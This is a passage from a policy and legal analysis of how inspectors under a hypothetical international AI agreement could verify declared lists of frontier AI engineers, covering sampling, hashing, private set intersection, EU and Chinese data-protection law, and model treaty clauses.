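Article 38 of the PIPL governs providing personal information outside China's territory, so it arguably doesn't cover an inspector who reads a list on a screen in Beijing and takes nothing away. But if her report to Vienna names any engineers, she has taken their personal information abroad. A laboratory would want the CAC's written opinion before the visit, and it would still have to deal with the blocking provisions, which make no exception for someone who reads the list in China.

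### Checking a random sample

Suppose 40 of the 800 declared names are false, because the people don't exist or left years ago. The inspector picks *n* rows at random and checks them against employment records. The chance that she picks only genuine rows is

(760/800) × (759/799) × (758/798) × …

with one factor for each row. The first factor is 0.95, because 760 of the 800 rows are genuine, and each later factor is slightly smaller because a genuine row has left the pool. After 56 rows the product is 5.1 per cent, and after 57 it is 4.8 per cent. A sample of 57 therefore gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, and she never opens the other 743 records.

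Sampling is much worse at finding a few false entries. If there were only 10, she would need 206 records for the same confidence, and if only one, 760. The laboratory must also commit to its list before she draws the sample and have no influence over the draw. The agreement could keep both the names and the records of the other 743 people from her by letting the laboratory lodge 800 numbered envelopes, on paper or in electronic form, and open only the ones she picks.

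No sample of the declared list, however large, can reveal an omission, because the list contains only people the laboratory declared. To look for omitted engineers, an inspector has to sample the payroll. If the laboratory has hidden 40 engineers among 1,200 employees who are on the payroll but not on the list, a random sample of 86 of those employees has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the engineers.

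The inspector must then recognise the engineer from the record. This is harder than spotting a false entry, because a hidden engineer, unlike an invented employee, has a genuine contract, and it may describe her as a data analyst. If only 20 of the 40 records revealed the work, the inspector would need to read 166 records. She would do better to ask for more detail on each person she samples, such as building access logs and computer accounts. Engineers paid by another company would not appear on this payroll.

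The samples of 57 and 86 together disclose the names of 143 of the laboratory's 2,000 employees. This makes the check easier to justify as proportionate under the GDPR, but the regulation applies even to a single record, so showing one to the verification body still needs a lawful route. In China, the full list of 800 was already below the numerical thresholds, and exporting important data requires a security assessment whatever the quantity.

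A random sample also reveals a good deal about the whole list. If 15 per cent of the 57 sampled rows show work on Chinese chips, a foreign agency can estimate that between 50 and 190 of the 800 people on the list do such work. Sampling therefore protects individual engineers better than it protects state secrets, and the Chinese authorities could still classify the sampled project field as important data.

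### Why hashed identity numbers are weak

The laboratory could use a *hash function* to replace each identity number with a code. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can calculate the text from the code. If the laboratory and the tax office both hashed the identity numbers in their records, an inspector could compare the codes without seeing the numbers. One mistyped digit would produce a completely different code, so she would have to investigate a mismatch before concluding that an entry was false.

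The weakness of hashing is that an attacker can guess the text and hash each guess. *Hashing PII does not protect privacy* (Cook, 2019) gives a simple example. If someone has hashed either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which code matches.

Identity numbers have more possible values than that, but still too few. According to Microsoft's *China resident identity card (PRC) number*, the 18 digits consist of a six-digit address code, an eight-digit date of birth, a three-digit order code and a check digit. Sayari's *Using Chinese ID Numbers in Investigations* links the address codes to 2,862 county-level divisions, or about 3,000. People of working age have about 18,000 possible birth dates, which is 49 years' worth, and the order code has 1,000 values. The check digit adds nothing because it follows from the other 17. That leaves

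3,000 × 18,000 × 1,000 = 5.4 × 10¹⁰ possible numbers.

One high-end gaming graphics card can test about 27 billion guesses a second against SHA-256, a common hash function, so it could try every number in about two seconds. Including address codes that China has retired would raise the total, but not by enough to make guessing impractical. The number of possible French social security numbers is similar, and there are fewer than a billion possible American ones.

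Deliberately slow hash functions, like those used to protect passwords, would delay guessing but not prevent it. If each guess took a tenth of a second on one processor, a state with 10,000 processors would still finish guessing in about six days. Mixing a secret key into every hash would stop outsiders from guessing the names, but both lists would need the same key, and whoever held it could run the guesses.

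### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection* is a method by which two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. It needs no common key. Suppose the verification body has collected the identity numbers of 300 engineers from informants and other sources, and wants to know which of them are on a ministry's list of 800. In one standard version:

1. The ministry and the body each choose a secret number, which they never share.
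2. Each converts its identity numbers into large numbers by a public method. It then scrambles each one by raising it to the power of its secret number and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime number.
3. They exchange the scrambled lists. The ministry shuffles its own list first.
4. The ministry scrambles the body's list a second time, with the ministry's secret, and returns it in the same order. The body scrambles the ministry's list a second time with its own secret.
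5. The body looks for values that appear in both doubly scrambled lists.

This works because the order of the two scramblings makes no difference. Suppose the prime is 23, the ministry's secret is 3, the body's secret is 5, and an identity number becomes 2. The ministry's scrambling gives 2³ = 8. The body's then gives 8⁵, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. In the other order, 2⁵ leaves 9, and 9³ again leaves 16. A different entry, 3, ends as 12, which doesn't match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secrets, and the body can't test guesses against the ministry's list without the ministry's help.

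The body might learn that 260 of the 300 engineers on its own list are on the ministry's list and 40 are not. The ministry would not learn whom the body had asked about, which would protect an informant who had named colleagues. But the body could fill its list with guesses, so the agreement would have to limit how many entries it may submit. The body will also often know only an engineer's name, which thousands of people in China may share. Adding the employer or date of birth would help if both sides recorded them in the same way.

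The method can't show whether either list is true. If the ministry supplies both the declaration and the payroll, it can remove the same 50 engineers from each, and the two will still match perfectly. The second list has to come from a source the state doesn't control, such as conference registrations, foreign patents or a foreign parent company's staff files. These sources will miss many system administrators and anyone the state has hidden carefully.

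### An intermediary that answers questions

The state could instead give its records to an intermediary that answers questions fixed by the agreement. The body might ask how many of the 800 were on the March payroll, or how many undeclared employees had accounts on the computers that train large models. If the intermediary reported 12 such undeclared employees, the body would have grounds to ask for their records and would see no others.

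The intermediary could be an audit firm, an institute in a neutral country or a computer that both sides had inspected. Scher and Thiergart describe rerunning parts of declared AI work in a mutually trusted data centre, one that every party considers secure enough not to leak. They call this difficult. A machine that only compared staff lists would be much simpler and easier to inspect, but it would still depend on the state to supply complete records.

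Answers that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. If the intermediary reveals that 120 people work on a project and that 119 of them were hired before March 2025, one person on the project was hired in or after that month. Anyone who knows that the Paris engineer was the only person hired in that period then knows that she works on the project. Refusing to answer questions about small groups would not help, because the groups here have 120 and 119 people. The intermediary would have to check each question against earlier ones. It could also add small random errors to its answers, but an inspector looking for a handful of missing engineers can't use a count that may be wrong by five.

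If each country has its own intermediary, the names stay in that country and only the results of the checks are sent abroad. A single intermediary in Singapore would need both the Paris and the Beijing lists to be transferred there. Separate intermediaries are therefore easier to arrange legally, but they are harder to trust because Chinese intelligence law would apply to the one in Beijing. Foreign staff could monitor its work, but if they could read the names, that would again raise the legal problem of transferring the data abroad.

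The intermediary's independence also matters in EU law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, explain that when a firm processes data for a client, whether the data are personal depends on the client's ability to identify people. They also cite a ruling that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data if it decides why and how others use them. A verification body that directs the intermediary may therefore be legally responsible for names it never sees. A statute that gave the intermediary its own task would reduce this risk.

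### When coded data are personal data

EU law on replacing names with codes now depends largely on *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB first replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

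The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data are not personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people depends on what the sender knew when it collected the data, so it applied to the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which had sent the data to Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. The CJEU sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which is very closely modelled on the GDPR, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*.

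A French ministry that sent 800 coded rows to the verification body would still have to inform the staff, unless an exception applied. If the body had the right to demand the name behind a code, the whole list would probably be personal data for the body too, because the EDPB considers a recipient reasonably likely to use any means the law gives it to obtain the identifying information. An inspection regime without that right would be very weak.

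Member states create a further problem. Under the draft guidelines, coded data are also personal for a recipient that is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the people. The EDPB includes foreign intelligence agencies among those who might identify people, and warns that laws limiting domestic law enforcement may not apply to them. It gives contractual bans little weight. A treaty ban should count for more, but the EDPB would disregard even a legal prohibition if there were strong evidence that people were likely to break it.

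The rows may also identify people without any key. If only one person on the list has a particular combination of role, project and starting date, a colleague or anyone who had read her public profile could recognise her. Under the draft, one identifiable person brings the whole dataset under the GDPR unless the parties handle her row separately.

The judgment did not decide whether sending coded data abroad is a transfer when only the sender can identify the people. The EDPB says that such a sender must still meet all its GDPR obligations for the data, so a cautious ministry would follow the transfer rules. Private set intersection doesn't avoid the issue, because the body learns from a match that a person it already knows is on the list. A bare count, such as "all 800 are on the payroll", is probably anonymous.

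Chinese law gives less weight to who holds the key. Article 73 of the PIPL distinguishes de-identified information, which someone can link to a person by using additional information, from anonymised information, which nobody can link back to a person. Only anonymised information falls outside the law. The coded list is therefore probably still personal information as long as the Beijing laboratory keeps a table linking codes to names, and sending it abroad is an export. Codes also leave the project field visible, and that field could be important data even without names. A count of matches would be much easier to export.

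### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may soon add rules on pseudonymised (coded) data to the GDPR. The original Digital Omnibus proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, but a Council draft of February 2026 removed that change, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal.

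The law firm sees the new article as reflecting *EDPS v SRB* and the EDPB's draft, but critics think it would go further. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the Austrian privacy group noyb, reports that codes and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide whether their own data were personal.

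If the critics are right, a research institute that received a coded French list might not be covered by the GDPR at all. A verification body that could demand the names would benefit less, because it could still identify everyone. The change is not yet law. Lewis Silkin noted on 10 November that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position, and that EU leaders aimed to finish the whole set of reforms by the end of 2027.

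### Checks that still need a name

How much a verifier has to know about a person depends on the check.

| Check | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| Declared staff are on the payroll | A count of matches, if the two lists come from independent sources |
| An undeclared employee works on frontier AI | Codes to choose the sample, then detailed records of the people in it |
| A colleague named by an informant is on the list | The name, which the body already has, and a yes or no from an intermediary |
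| People who left a project have not joined a secret one | Usually their names or identity numbers, to trace them to a new employer |
| An engineer's account agrees with the declaration | An interview with her |

An inspector can choose row 412 for an interview without knowing whose row it is. She then has to confirm that the person who arrives is the one listed, and not a colleague the laboratory has coached. Normally she would check the person's identity document against the list. An intermediary could do this so that she never saw the name, but the inspector would still see the interviewee's face and hear about their career. In a field where many researchers have public profiles, that is often enough to identify someone.

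Interviews also disclose other people's names. An engineer asked who assigned her work or sat beside her during a training run will name colleagues, and the inspector needs those answers to find inconsistencies between witnesses. Replacing every name with a row number would slow the conversation and require someone in the room to hold the key matching numbers to names. If that person worked for the government, the engineer would probably say less.

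The inspector therefore needs the names of the people she interviews, but not all 800 names. The laboratory can also draw conclusions from whom she chooses. If she receives a tip and calls in one engineer a week later, the laboratory may guess that this engineer is the informant or the person the tip was about. She could hide the reason by also calling in 19 randomly chosen colleagues, but she would then learn 19 more people's names.

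## The legal basis a treaty would need

Inspectors have to know the identities of the engineers they interview, so an AI agreement needs a legal basis for disclosing records about named people. That basis has three layers: a treaty that obliges each state to disclose the records, national laws that oblige employers to produce them, and rules that bind the verification body that reads them. The table shows what goes wrong when only one layer is missing.

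| Missing layer | Paris | Beijing | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty to disclose | France can stop the disclosures without breaking a promise | The ordinary export routes apply, and China may refuse | A later Congress can stop the disclosures without breaking a promise |
| National law binding employers | The laboratory has no reliable ground for disclosing staff records | A manager who opens the payroll risks prosecution | The laboratory can refuse |
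| Rules binding the verification body | The ministry lacks the safeguards it needs for a transfer | China has a good security reason to refuse | Engineers have no remedy if an inspector leaks their names |

The United States once joined an inspection treaty before its national law was ready. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing statute until October 1998, and companies sent their first declarations in 2000. For about three years, the United States was bound to declare its chemical industry but couldn't make companies report. For its nuclear protocol with the IAEA, it passed the law before the protocol took effect. The Senate approved the protocol in 2004, Congress passed the statute in 2006, and the protocol entered into force in 2009. This avoided a breach, but the protocol took effect more than ten years after it was signed.

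The verification body's data rules also have to be in place before it receives any names. States that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention set up a preparatory commission, which worked for four years before the inspectorate opened. A similar commission for an AI agreement could write these rules and appoint the body's independent supervisor.

### Fundamental rights and the treaty itself

In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold about each traveller. Airlines would have sent Canada these data for every passenger flying there from the EU, so that officials could look for terrorists and serious criminals before they landed. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to examine the agreement. In July 2017 the Court ruled in Opinion 1/15 that the EU could not conclude it in that form. According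 to the Court's press release, *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union and Canada* (2017), this was its first ruling on whether a draft international agreement complied with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Parts of the opinion would help the drafters of a personnel list. Kuner explains in *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (Verfassungsblog, 2017) that the Court accepted an international agreement as the kind of "law" the Charter requires for restricting rights. The Court also accepted the transfer of every passenger's data, because the purpose was to find people whom the authorities did not yet suspect. An inspector has a similar reason to search the records of the 1,200 undeclared employees in Paris.

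The Canadian agreement, as the Court of Justice of the European Union describes it, would also treat an airline that sent data under it as complying with the EU's transfer rules. A similar clause for laboratories would make clear that a private employer can rely on a treaty between public bodies when it discloses its payroll records.

The EU-Canada agreement on passenger data failed because several provisions were too vague or went beyond what was strictly necessary. A law that restricts data protection must specify "in what circumstances and under which conditions" officials may use the data (quoted in Information Law and Policy Centre, *Transferring personal data outside the EU*, 2017). The Court objected even to the "etc." in a heading about frequent-flyer benefits. Canada could have kept every passenger's data for up to five years, including data on people who had left the country without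 arousing suspicion. It could also have passed data to governments that had neither an equivalent agreement with the EU nor an adequacy decision. The Court required that passengers be notified individually when officials used or disclosed their data, though officials could delay notice to protect an investigation. It also required supervision by a fully independent authority.

A treaty would therefore probably fail if it required states to declare "relevant AI personnel and associated records" or let the verification body circulate the Paris list to every member government.

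An adverse opinion stops an agreement from entering into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its own treaties. The Court took 27 months to deliver Opinion 1/15, and the EU and Canada did not sign a replacement until October 2024. A delay that long could make an AI agreement obsolete. The EU should ask for an opinion as soon as the text is settled, before other states have ratified it.

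A demand from the UN Security Council would not avoid this review. In 2001 a Security Council committee linked Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The lower EU court held that it could not, in general, review a measure that carried out a Security Council resolution. The higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Communities, disagreed in 2008, according to its press release *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat’s funds* (2008). It reviewed the EU regulation and annulled it because nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The ruling did not affect the resolution itself, so European states could have a duty to the UN that European law did not let them carry out.

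In *Kadi v Council and Commission (Common Foreign and Security Policy)* (2008), the Court also considered the articles of the EU treaty that protect some older agreements and allow states to carry out obligations to maintain peace. It held that these articles do not permit departures from human rights. In a second judgment, in 2013, it required the EU authorities to provide evidence for at least one of their reasons for listing a person. If the evidence is secret, the judges may examine it without showing it to the person.

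If the Security Council demanded names for an AI inspection, as it did for weapons inspections in Iraq in Resolution 1441, a French engineer could therefore still challenge the EU measure implementing the demand. The judgments do not require officials to warn people before every intrusive step. The Court accepted that an asset freeze must come as a surprise, and an unannounced payroll check has a similar justification.

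Article 96 of the GDPR would not exempt a new AI agreement from the regulation. It keeps in force agreements on transferring personal data that member states concluded before 24 May 2016, provided the agreements complied with the EU law of the time. As the EDPB notes, this protection lasts only until the parties amend, replace or revoke the agreement. Adding a personnel list to an older arms control treaty would amend the treaty and so end the protection.

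### Whether the EU has to join

France could try to join the treaty without the EU. According to the GDPR's preamble, member states may make agreements that involve transferring personal data abroad, provided that these agreements protect people adequately and do not affect EU law. But under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. A treaty with its own rules on notice, complaints and transfers might well have that effect.

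The EU's participation would also give the treaty a higher rank. The GDPR overrides a new treaty that France concludes alone, but an EU agreement overrides the GDPR, though not the Charter. The EU could therefore agree on special transfer rules for laboratories, as long as the protection remained essentially equivalent to the EU's own.

The EU could not easily join in place of its member states, because they remain responsible for national security and their armed forces. The safest form is a *mixed agreement*, which both the EU and its member states join. Mixed agreements are slow to ratify. For example, the EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since 2017, but France had still not ratified it in 2025. An AI agreement would need a provisional application clause that covered the safeguards as well as the duty to disclose, because otherwise people's names would be disclosed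 before they had access to the agreement's remedies.

The EU's decision to join needs a legal basis too. In Opinion 1/15, on a draft agreement with Canada about airline passenger data, the Court of Justice found from the draft's aims and content that security and data protection were inseparable, and it required a legal basis for each. An AI agreement with detailed data clauses would probably need Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which covers data protection, as well as a basis for its limits on AI. If the EU treated those limits as foreign policy, member governments would normally have to agree unanimously, while Article 16 requires only a qualified majority and gives Parliament a full role. The Court allows two legal bases only if their procedures are compatible, so the EU's lawyers would have to reconcile these two.

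If the agreement were open only to states, the EU's Council could authorise the member states to ratify it in the EU's interest, as it did for Convention 108+ in 2019. It is less clear that such a treaty would rank above the GDPR, because the EU itself would not be a party.

### Ratification and approval in China

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify several kinds of agreement, including those that conflict with Chinese statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, first examines the text and submits it to the Committee. The State Council can approve some lesser agreements on its own, but its approval alone would be a poor basis for an agreement that changed how the PIPL and the DSL apply.

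The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the DSL in June 2021 and the PIPL in August 2021, so it can amend both laws at the same session in which it ratifies the agreement. A separate decision could impose the reporting duty on laboratories, penalise refusal and protect managers who comply. China could do all this within a few months if its leaders wanted the agreement.

The treaty text has to be specific because the PIPL's treaty clause covers only conditions for exporting personal information, and says that they "may be followed". The treaty should state:

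- which fields may leave China, who receives them and under what safeguards;
- that the treaty's conditions replace the ordinary export routes and separate consent, and satisfy the security assessment required of a ministry;
- that China has assessed those fields and will not later classify them as important data or state secrets to withhold them;
- which Chinese authority gives the approval that Article 41 of the PIPL and Article 36 of the DSL may require.

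The Chinese version should use 应当 ("shall") for these duties.

The Hague Evidence Convention shows how a treaty can supply such an approval. Under the convention, foreign courts send requests for evidence in civil cases to China's Ministry of Justice. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, which cites an official commentary on the PIPL, a request sent this way should satisfy Article 41. But the convention handles requests one at a time. An AI agreement would need standing approval for all the agreed records, with a certificate that a laboratory manager could keep on file.

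A later government could still look for legal grounds not to comply. China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023, for example, provides that applying a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. Even if precise drafting makes a refusal a clear breach of the treaty, the security services could order one anyway.

### Three routes in the United States

The president can take an AI agreement to the Senate, conclude it alone as an *executive agreement*, or ask both houses of Congress to approve it by statute.

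| Route | Votes needed | Effect on the San Francisco list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Binds the United States internationally | Normally needs a statute before a laboratory must comply |
| Executive agreement | None | Can satisfy the bulk data rule's exemption for international agreements | Creates no power to search an unwilling laboratory; a later president can usually withdraw |
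| Agreement approved by statute | A majority in each house, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes | Can approve the agreement and bind laboratories in one act | A later Congress can repeal it |

The Supreme Court explained in *Medellín v Texas* (2008) that a Senate treaty can bind the United States internationally, but American courts can enforce it only if the treaty itself is meant to have that effect or Congress passes a statute. An AI agreement would require warrants and penalties, so its supporters should plan for a statute whichever route they choose.

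An executive agreement might suit a pilot with volunteer laboratories. It would be a weak basis for limits on military AI, because American arms control law generally requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the government limits its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Congress can approve arms control by joint resolution, without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs, as it did in 1972 for the first Soviet-American limits on offensive nuclear missiles.

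Approval by statute looks best for a personnel list because one vote could create both the international promise and the power to enforce it at home. Whichever route is used, inspections would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the warrant procedures based on it, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits.

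### The exit in the UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires states to help each other obtain electronic evidence. Under Article 36, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a state transferring personal data must follow its own law and its international obligations, and it need not transfer data that its data protection law forbids it to provide. In that case, it may seek to attach conditions that would make the transfer lawful. The receiving state may pass the data to a third country or an international organisation only with the sending state's authorisation.

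This exit made it easier for states with very different laws to agree on one text. China, France and the EU all signed on the opening day in October 2025, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States did not, and the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". By early November 2026 the convention had 95 signatories and three ratifications, according to *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito* in the Honduran newspaper La Prensa. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to the UN's crime office, UNODC.

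Article 36 also protects people from abusive requests, because a state with a strong data protection law can use it to refuse them. FIRE, an American free-speech group, objects in *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* that the convention covers any crime with a possible sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticising the government.

A verification treaty would defeat its own purpose if it let parties withhold information that their domestic law protects. France could promise a complete list of AI personnel, leave the GDPR unchanged, and then cite it when an inspector asked for the payroll. China could do the same with the PIPL. Neither would be in breach, because the treaty would have allowed the refusal.

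Article 40 of the cybercrime convention is a better model, because it forbids states to refuse legal assistance on the ground of bank secrecy. An AI agreement could likewise forbid states to refuse on the ground of data protection, data security or secrecy laws. The treaty would then have to limit what the verification body may do with people's names, to replace the protection that Article 36 gives individuals.

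Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code of treaty law, supports a treaty with no exemption for conflicts with domestic law. It bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. China is a party to the Convention, while France and the United States are not, but the rule is widely accepted as customary law that binds them too. The one exception, in Article 46, applies when a state's consent to a treaty manifestly violated a fundamentally important domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. A conflict with data protection law would not normally qualify.

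Article 27 operates only between the parties to the treaty. If a French court forbids the transfer, the United States can hold France responsible for the breach, but it cannot make the laboratory ignore the court. An engineer in Beijing could not use Article 27 as a defence to a charge of supplying secrets. Vietnam made this division between international and domestic law explicit when it ratified the cybercrime convention, declaring that its provisions are not self-executing and that Vietnam will apply them through its own constitution and laws.

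### Clauses on fields, purpose and retention

The drafters would have to turn these requirements into clauses that a laboratory can follow. The main clause on data might read:

> Each party declares the name, date of birth, employer, role and employment dates of every person who works on frontier AI development in its territory. Inspectors may read these people's identity numbers and project assignments at the laboratory. They may also read the names, job titles and departments of its other employees, and ask for more detail about any they select at random or for a stated reason.

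An annex would have to define "frontier AI development", perhaps by the computing power a project uses and the tasks its staff perform. The clause would give the Paris laboratory a closed list of data fields to disclose, as the EU Court of Justice requires in Opinion 1/15. The list leaves out payslips, which can contain sensitive data. German payslips, for example, show church tax, which reveals some employees' religion. The Court required a "particularly solid justification" for transferring sensitive data to Canada, and confirming that someone works at a laboratory does not give an inspector such a justification.

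Under the clause, China would export only the shorter list and keep project assignments in the country. It would still have to confirm in the treaty that the five exported fields are general data, and inspectors would need approval to read the assignments on site.

> The verification body uses personal data only to check compliance with this agreement. No party uses data obtained through the body to recruit, sanction or prosecute anyone, or to decide on a visa.

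The Court rejected vague purposes in the Canadian agreement, such as ensuring the "accountability of the public administration", so "international security" would not be precise enough in the treaty. A clause restricting how the names are used should reassure engineers on both sides, but it is difficult to enforce. If Washington refused visas to 30 people on the Beijing list, 25 of whom had published papers under their own names, China could suspect misuse but be unable to prove it, because Washington could have found most of the names in the papers. Keeping the names from Washington would protect the engineers better than banning misuse.

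> The body deletes a person's entry three years after she leaves the list. It may keep the entry longer only for a specific inquiry and with the independent supervisor's approval.

Under Opinion 1/15, Canada could not keep data on passengers who had raised no suspicion after they left, because the data no longer had even an indirect connection with the agreement's aim. A verifier, however, has to check that an engineer who leaves a declared project has not joined a secret one, which justifies keeping her entry for a time but not indefinitely. A three-year retention period would let an inspector investigate 30 people who left the Paris laboratory together two years earlier. The negotiators should base the period on how long a secret project could plausibly run, and record their reasoning for the Court.

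### Clauses on who may read the names

> The body gives no government personal data about anyone except the people that government declared. It reports suspected violations without names. An arbitration panel may examine the names if it needs them to decide a dispute.

This clause avoids the problem in the Canadian agreement, because names from the Paris list would not reach Washington or Beijing. European guidance also gives some support to the exception for arbitration. The EDPB normally requires the sender to authorise onward transfers, but it accepts that an agreement may allow some without authorisation, for instance when they are necessary for a legal claim. If the panel needed China's permission to read a row from the Beijing list, China could block evidence against itself.

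Member governments would have to judge an accusation without seeing all the evidence. If the body reported that 41 undeclared people in Beijing had accounts on a training cluster, members would know the number, the dates and the kind of access, but not who the people were. Some members would consider that too little evidence, but the panel could confirm that the 41 were real and distinct people, which would answer most doubts about the report.

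Inspectors work only for the body and take no instructions from any government. A party may refuse individual inspectors, up to a quarter of the total. An inspector may read names from a rival state only if that state agrees.

An annex would have to name the rival states or set a procedure for identifying them, since "rival" has no legal meaning. Suppose the body employs 60 inspectors, including 10 Americans and 10 Chinese. China could refuse 15 people but would still have to admit the other 45, although any Americans among them could read only coded records in China. The clause satisfies China's main concern about espionage and gives the United States the same protection in San Francisco. European data protection law, which would apply in Paris, gives little weight to nationality as such, but a promise to exclude staff on loan would make unlawful onward transfers less likely.

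The restriction would be a serious drawback if most people who understood frontier training were American or Chinese. An American specialist could still study a coded row of the personnel list in Beijing and have a Brazilian colleague ask the engineer her questions.

### Clauses on leaks and complaints

> If personal data leaks, the body tells the declaring state within 24 hours and the people affected within 72 hours. It closes the affected accounts and lets an independent investigator examine its logs. Inspections continue at the laboratories.

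The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommends that the agreement set deadlines for breach notices, and expects the people affected to be told without undue delay if the risk to them is high. An engineer in Paris could then warn her family or change her telephone number. A leak could also give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) grounds to stop further declarations, so a hostile official might leak names himself. He would gain less from doing so if a leak stopped only the verification body's use of its central copy, while inspectors continued to read records on site.

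> Anyone whose data the body uses may complain to an independent tribunal. The tribunal can order the body to correct or delete data and to pay compensation. It can decide urgent cases within 48 hours and examine secret evidence in private. Its decisions bind the body, which may not claim immunity before the tribunal.

The chemical weapons inspectorate is a poor model for this clause because European law requires a stronger remedy for individuals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, although the director-general may waive an offender's immunity in serious cases. The EDPB advises a ministry to consult its data protection authority before concluding a binding agreement that replaces court remedies with another procedure, so France should show this clause to the CNIL during the negotiations.

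An engineer in Beijing would have the same rights on paper as one in Paris, but she might not dare to use them. A complaint to a foreign tribunal could look disloyal, and her employer could punish her without giving the complaint as the reason. The tribunal should accept confidential complaints and let the verification body's own supervisor bring a case for her. China may object to a foreign tribunal hearing its citizens' complaints, but the clause allowing them is easier to accept because the defendant would be the verification body, not the Chinese state.

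### Clauses on secrecy and refusal

> A party may redact the project field for people who do secret work, but not their names, employers or dates. It reports how many rows it has redacted. If the redacted rows exceed 5 per cent of a laboratory's list, the parties consult within 14 days. A panel of vetted experts may check a random sample of the redacted rows in a secure room, but may report only whether each assignment is permitted.

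The 40 people on the Pentagon contract in San Francisco are exactly 5 per cent of that laboratory's list. If the company moved another 300 to military work, the covered rows would rise to 42.5 per cent and trigger consultations. Checking the sample would discourage smaller frauds. If 10 of the original 40 were working on a forbidden project, a random sample of 10 of those 40 rows would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

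A dishonest state could also move the whole project to an undeclared military laboratory. The treaty would therefore have to require declarations from every organisation doing frontier work, including the armed forces. China would have to agree to declare the people working on a project even if the project itself stayed secret. I expect this would be the hardest clause for both China and the United States to accept.

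> No party may refuse access on the ground that its law on data protection, data security or secrecy forbids it. If a party considers a particular disclosure dangerous, it must identify the record, give its reasons and offer another way to answer the inspector's question. The laboratory seals the record, and a panel decides within 14 days. If the party still refuses, the body reports that it cannot verify the declaration, and the party loses the agreement's benefits until it complies.

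Article 40 of the cybercrime convention provides a precedent for parts of this clause. It requires states to give reasons for refusing assistance and, in many cases, to consult the other side first. But it also allows states to refuse in order to protect their sovereignty, security or "other essential interests", and an AI agreement could not let the refusing state alone decide whether those grounds justify a refusal.

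The clause could conflict with a court order in France. If the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the transfer rules, the French government would have to obey, however quickly the panel decided. The agreement could give France six months to change its law or offer equivalent access, while inspectors continued checks that don't require names. China should get the same six months whether a court or a ministry caused the problem, because allowing the extra time only for court orders would encourage governments to arrange such orders. Benefits should be suspended immediately in both cases, so that a government that is cheating can't delay for six months without penalty.

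The treaty also needs a rule for states that withdraw. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects an agreement's safeguards to keep applying to data transferred before the agreement ends. The treaty should require the verification body to keep sealed records until any open dispute is resolved, so that a state cannot erase evidence by withdrawing.

### Whether states would accept the clauses

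Few governments would accept such a treaty today. The UN cybercrime convention lets states refuse transfers under their own data laws, while this treaty would remove that option and let inspectors test military secrets. Even the less demanding convention took about five years to negotiate and had only three ratifications a year after it opened for signature. Its signatories had also not settled the rules for their own conference. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that a meeting in January 2026 failed to agree on how outside groups could take part.

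The comparison with a cybercrime treaty is somewhat unfair, because such a treaty works best when nearly every country joins, while an AI agreement could begin with the few that have frontier laboratories. Those countries might also gain more from joining, such as access to chips or confidence that a rival was not racing ahead. But they include the governments with the most to hide, and a small membership does not make it easier for the United States or China to admit inspectors chosen by the other.

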